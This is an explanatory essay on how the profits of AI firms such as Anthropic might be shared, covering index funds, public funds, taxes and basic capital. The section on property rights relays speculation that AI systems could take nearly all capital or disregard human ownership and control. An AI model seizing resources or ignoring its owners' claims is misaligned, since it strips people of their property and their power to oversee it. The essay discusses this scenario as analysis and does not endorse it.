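Large listings have often disappointed early public buyers. *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company* (Phillips, 2026) finds that five of six very large technology listings, from Facebook's onwards, traded below their first-day close six months later.

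Many savers will own part of Anthropic through index funds without choosing to. The company joins the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December under fast-track rules (MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100*, 2026). Funds that follow the index may buy roughly $6 billion of its shares, according to estimates in Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). That is about 0.4% of the company. Savers in funds that follow the S&P 500 may have to wait at least 12 months (Terzo's *He Wants Anthropic in His S&P 500 401(k)*, 2026).

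The public also had an indirect stake long before the listing, through Amazon and Google, whose shares anyone can buy. Together the two companies owned 28% of Anthropic when it listed. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon booked a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its holding (Fortune, 2026).

This exposure is heavily diluted, though. At the offer price, Google's stake was worth about $200 billion. That was 4% of the stock market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which Caproasia puts at $4.7 trillion in April. If Anthropic's value rose tenfold and nothing else changed, Alphabet's would rise by less than 40%. If the two companies' shareholders resemble American shareholders in general, the poorest half of Americans owned less than 0.3% of Anthropic this way.

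### Four ways to divide the same profits

An invented example shows how much the terms of sale matter. Suppose an AI company will pay out a total of $10 trillion in a boom or $1 trillion in an ordinary future, in today's money. The "insiders" are its founders, staff and early backers. The table gives the payouts in a boom first, then those in an ordinary future.

| Illustrative arrangement | Insiders | Other shareholders | Charity | Public fund |
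|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders keep 80% | $8tn / $0.8tn | $2tn / $0.2tn | none | none |
| Insiders sell until they own 20% | $2tn / $0.2tn | $8tn / $0.8tn | none | none |
| Total returns capped at $1 trillion, charity gets the rest | $0.8tn / $0.8tn | $0.2tn / $0.2tn | $9tn / nothing | none |
| Public fund takes half | $4tn / $0.4tn | $1tn / $0.1tn | none | $5tn / $0.5tn |

The second row leaves out what the buyers paid. Suppose everyone puts the chance of a boom at 10% and no one demands extra return for taking risk. The company is then worth $1.9 trillion, and the insiders receive $1.14 trillion for the 60% they sell. They end up with $3.14 trillion in a boom, instead of the $8 trillion they would have had without selling, and $1.34 trillion instead of $0.8 trillion in an ordinary future. The buyers gain $4.86 trillion in a boom and lose $0.54 trillion otherwise.

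A sale at full price therefore moves wealth from insiders to buyers if AI turns out better than the price implied, and from buyers to insiders if it turns out worse. A government that bought half the company at full price would gain or lose like any other buyer, while one that took the shares as a tax would gain in either case.

Selling widely also spreads the gains only among people who can afford to buy. If the other shareholders resembled American shareholders in general, the poorest half of Americans would receive 1% of the $8 trillion, or about $470 each before subtracting what they paid. A public fund that divided its $5 trillion equally would give every American about $14,700, but people in other countries would get nothing. The charity could give everyone in the world about $1,100, but it would have nothing to give without a boom, and even in a boom it would depend on courts being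 willing to enforce its claim.

Control doesn't always follow the money:

- If insiders keep 80%, they make the decisions.
- If they sell until they own 20% and every share has one vote, the other shareholders can replace the board. Many people own shares through funds, so fund managers would cast many of the votes. With a special share like the one Anthropic's founders hold, the insiders would still decide.
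- Under the cap, investors might still run the company while the charity waits to be paid. If the charity also controls the company, as OpenAI's nonprofit did, a small board decides both how to run it and how to spend most of the profits.
- A public fund with half the votes could block the insiders, and they could block it.

A charity could also become the kind of concentration of wealth that its founders wanted to avoid. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. If a foundation earned 25% a year and spent only the minimum, it would grow by about 20% a year and be about 38 times as large after 20 years. For this reason, Trammell and Patel expect foundations that spend slowly to own a growing share of the world's wealth.

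The example holds profits fixed so that only their division changes. In practice, a cap or a forced transfer might leave the company with less capital and therefore smaller profits.

### Would property rights survive?

All four arrangements depend on courts still enforcing ownership after AI has transformed the economy. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Mowshowitz doubts that they will. If AI systems can legally own property and invest better than people, he expects them to end up with nearly all the capital. If they can't own property, they may have little reason to respect what people own. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares a legal claim on a superhuman AI to waving a card that says "I OWN YOU" at the sea.

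*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models the possibility that AI systems control some capital. This capital affects a country's people in the same way as foreign-owned capital, because they don't receive the income from it. If AI systems took 90% of the income from capital, even perfect redistribution would divide only the remaining 10% among people. Inequality between people might even fall, because the rich would have lost most of what they owned.

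This objection applies equally to all four arrangements, but it is a reason to sell early and spend the money, since a share pays nothing in a future where nobody honours it. A less extreme version is more relevant to founders. Mowshowitz expects heavy taxes or outright confiscation if voters keep real power and a few people own almost everything.

### Could competition share the gains instead?

Some people think competition will pass the benefits of AI on to everyone through lower prices. It might well pass most of AI developers' profits on to customers or suppliers. If AI made everything 99% cheaper, someone with $2,000 a year could buy what $200,000 buys today.

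But that person needs the $2,000. Mowshowitz points out that people with no capital would starve if nobody would pay them to work, however cheap food became. Competition between AI developers doesn't solve this if the profits they lose go to the owners of chips, robots or land.

People also disagree about whether inequality would matter if everyone were rich. Mowshowitz would be happy to live very well while somebody else owned a galaxy, provided the political system was stable. The economist Tom Holden argues that differences in what people consume matter more than differences in what they own. Wealth can buy political power, which is a problem for both views. People who live comfortably on public payments could lose them if a few owners gained control of the government.

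### Taxing whoever owns the shares

A government can redistribute the profits without owning shares, and if the economy grew fast enough, a small tax could raise a lot of money. At 30% growth a year, world output would rise from about $125 trillion to $1,700 trillion in ten years. A 1% tax on that output would give everyone in the world about $2,000 a year.

Stopping ownership from compounding would take a larger tax, but not an extreme one. In the example with returns of 30% and 25%, an extra tax of one sixth on private investors' returns would reduce those returns to 25% and hold the investors' share of wealth at 20%. If the government gave the proceeds to everyone else and they invested the money, a tax of about 13% would be enough.

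Trammell and Patel think automation would make redistribution easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage them to work. But they also think that when machines drive growth, a tax that discourages saving lowers the growth rate. They expect taxes on large inheritances to do less damage, since people seem to care less about money they leave behind than about money they spend.

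The greater problem is that capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade if returns were 5%, but after a year if they were 100%. Robot factories also wouldn't need to stay near skilled workers. Trammell and Patel therefore think a high tax on capital would need international agreement, and they aren't confident that countries would reach one.

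### Cash, shares or a public fund

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, compares ways of sharing the gains by how much control they give citizens over capital. A basic income gives citizens cash, and their only control is voting for the politicians who set the taxes and payments. A public fund also gives the state a shareholder's rights, so the state receives dividends even if the company moves abroad. Basic capital gives each citizen their own shares, with dividends and votes that don't pass through the state.

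Trammell and Ho also describe a more extreme option, in which citizens could physically switch off machines they owned. This would replace the power workers have today when they strike. Trammell and Ho admit the idea might sound cartoonish and would carry immense risks.

The case for going beyond cash payments is that a government might stop paying people whose work it no longer needs. Trammell and Ho don't think this is inevitable, since rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people who don't work. People who wanted more security could also buy shares with their basic income. But some would save too little, and widely held capital might protect everyone, including people who would never have bought any, from domination by a few owners. A public fund could also buy stakes in private companies that aren't open to small savers.

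In terms of income, taxing capital and giving it away can come to exactly the same thing. Suppose someone's capital earns y a year and the average is ȳ. If the government taxes all such income at the rate τ and divides the proceeds equally, that person receives

(1 − τ) × y + τ × ȳ

The formula is the same if the government takes a fraction τ of all capital and divides it equally among everyone. If capital income averages $100,000 per person and τ is 50%, someone with no capital of their own gets $50,000 either way, and someone whose capital earned $10 million gets $5.05 million.

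A basic income may fall behind basic capital over time. Growiec and colleagues expect owners who pay a capital tax to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than profits. If profits grew by 25% a year and the basic income by 20%, after 20 years the basic income would be 44% of what it would have been had it kept pace. Basic capital keeps pace automatically, but it works only if people can't sell their shares, since otherwise the rich would end up owning them again. This restriction makes the shares less useful to someone who urgently needs money for medical treatment.

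Growiec and colleagues also warn against relying on a tax on AI use, such as a charge per token. In their model, AI software becomes so abundant that its share of total income shrinks, while the chips and robots it runs on stay scarce and earn nearly all of that income. A token tax would then raise less and less revenue relative to the size of the economy.

The same reasoning applies to AI shares, though the model leaves out the profits a developer could make from a lasting lead over its rivals. A founder who held only software, or a public fund that held only shares in companies that rent their computing power, could end up with a small part of an automated economy. Both would be safer if they sold some of those holdings and bought stakes in chip makers, data centres and robot factories.

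Basic capital would also give citizens less control than Trammell and Ho's ranking suggests if the shares came from a company like Anthropic, whose founders can outvote all its ordinary shareholders.
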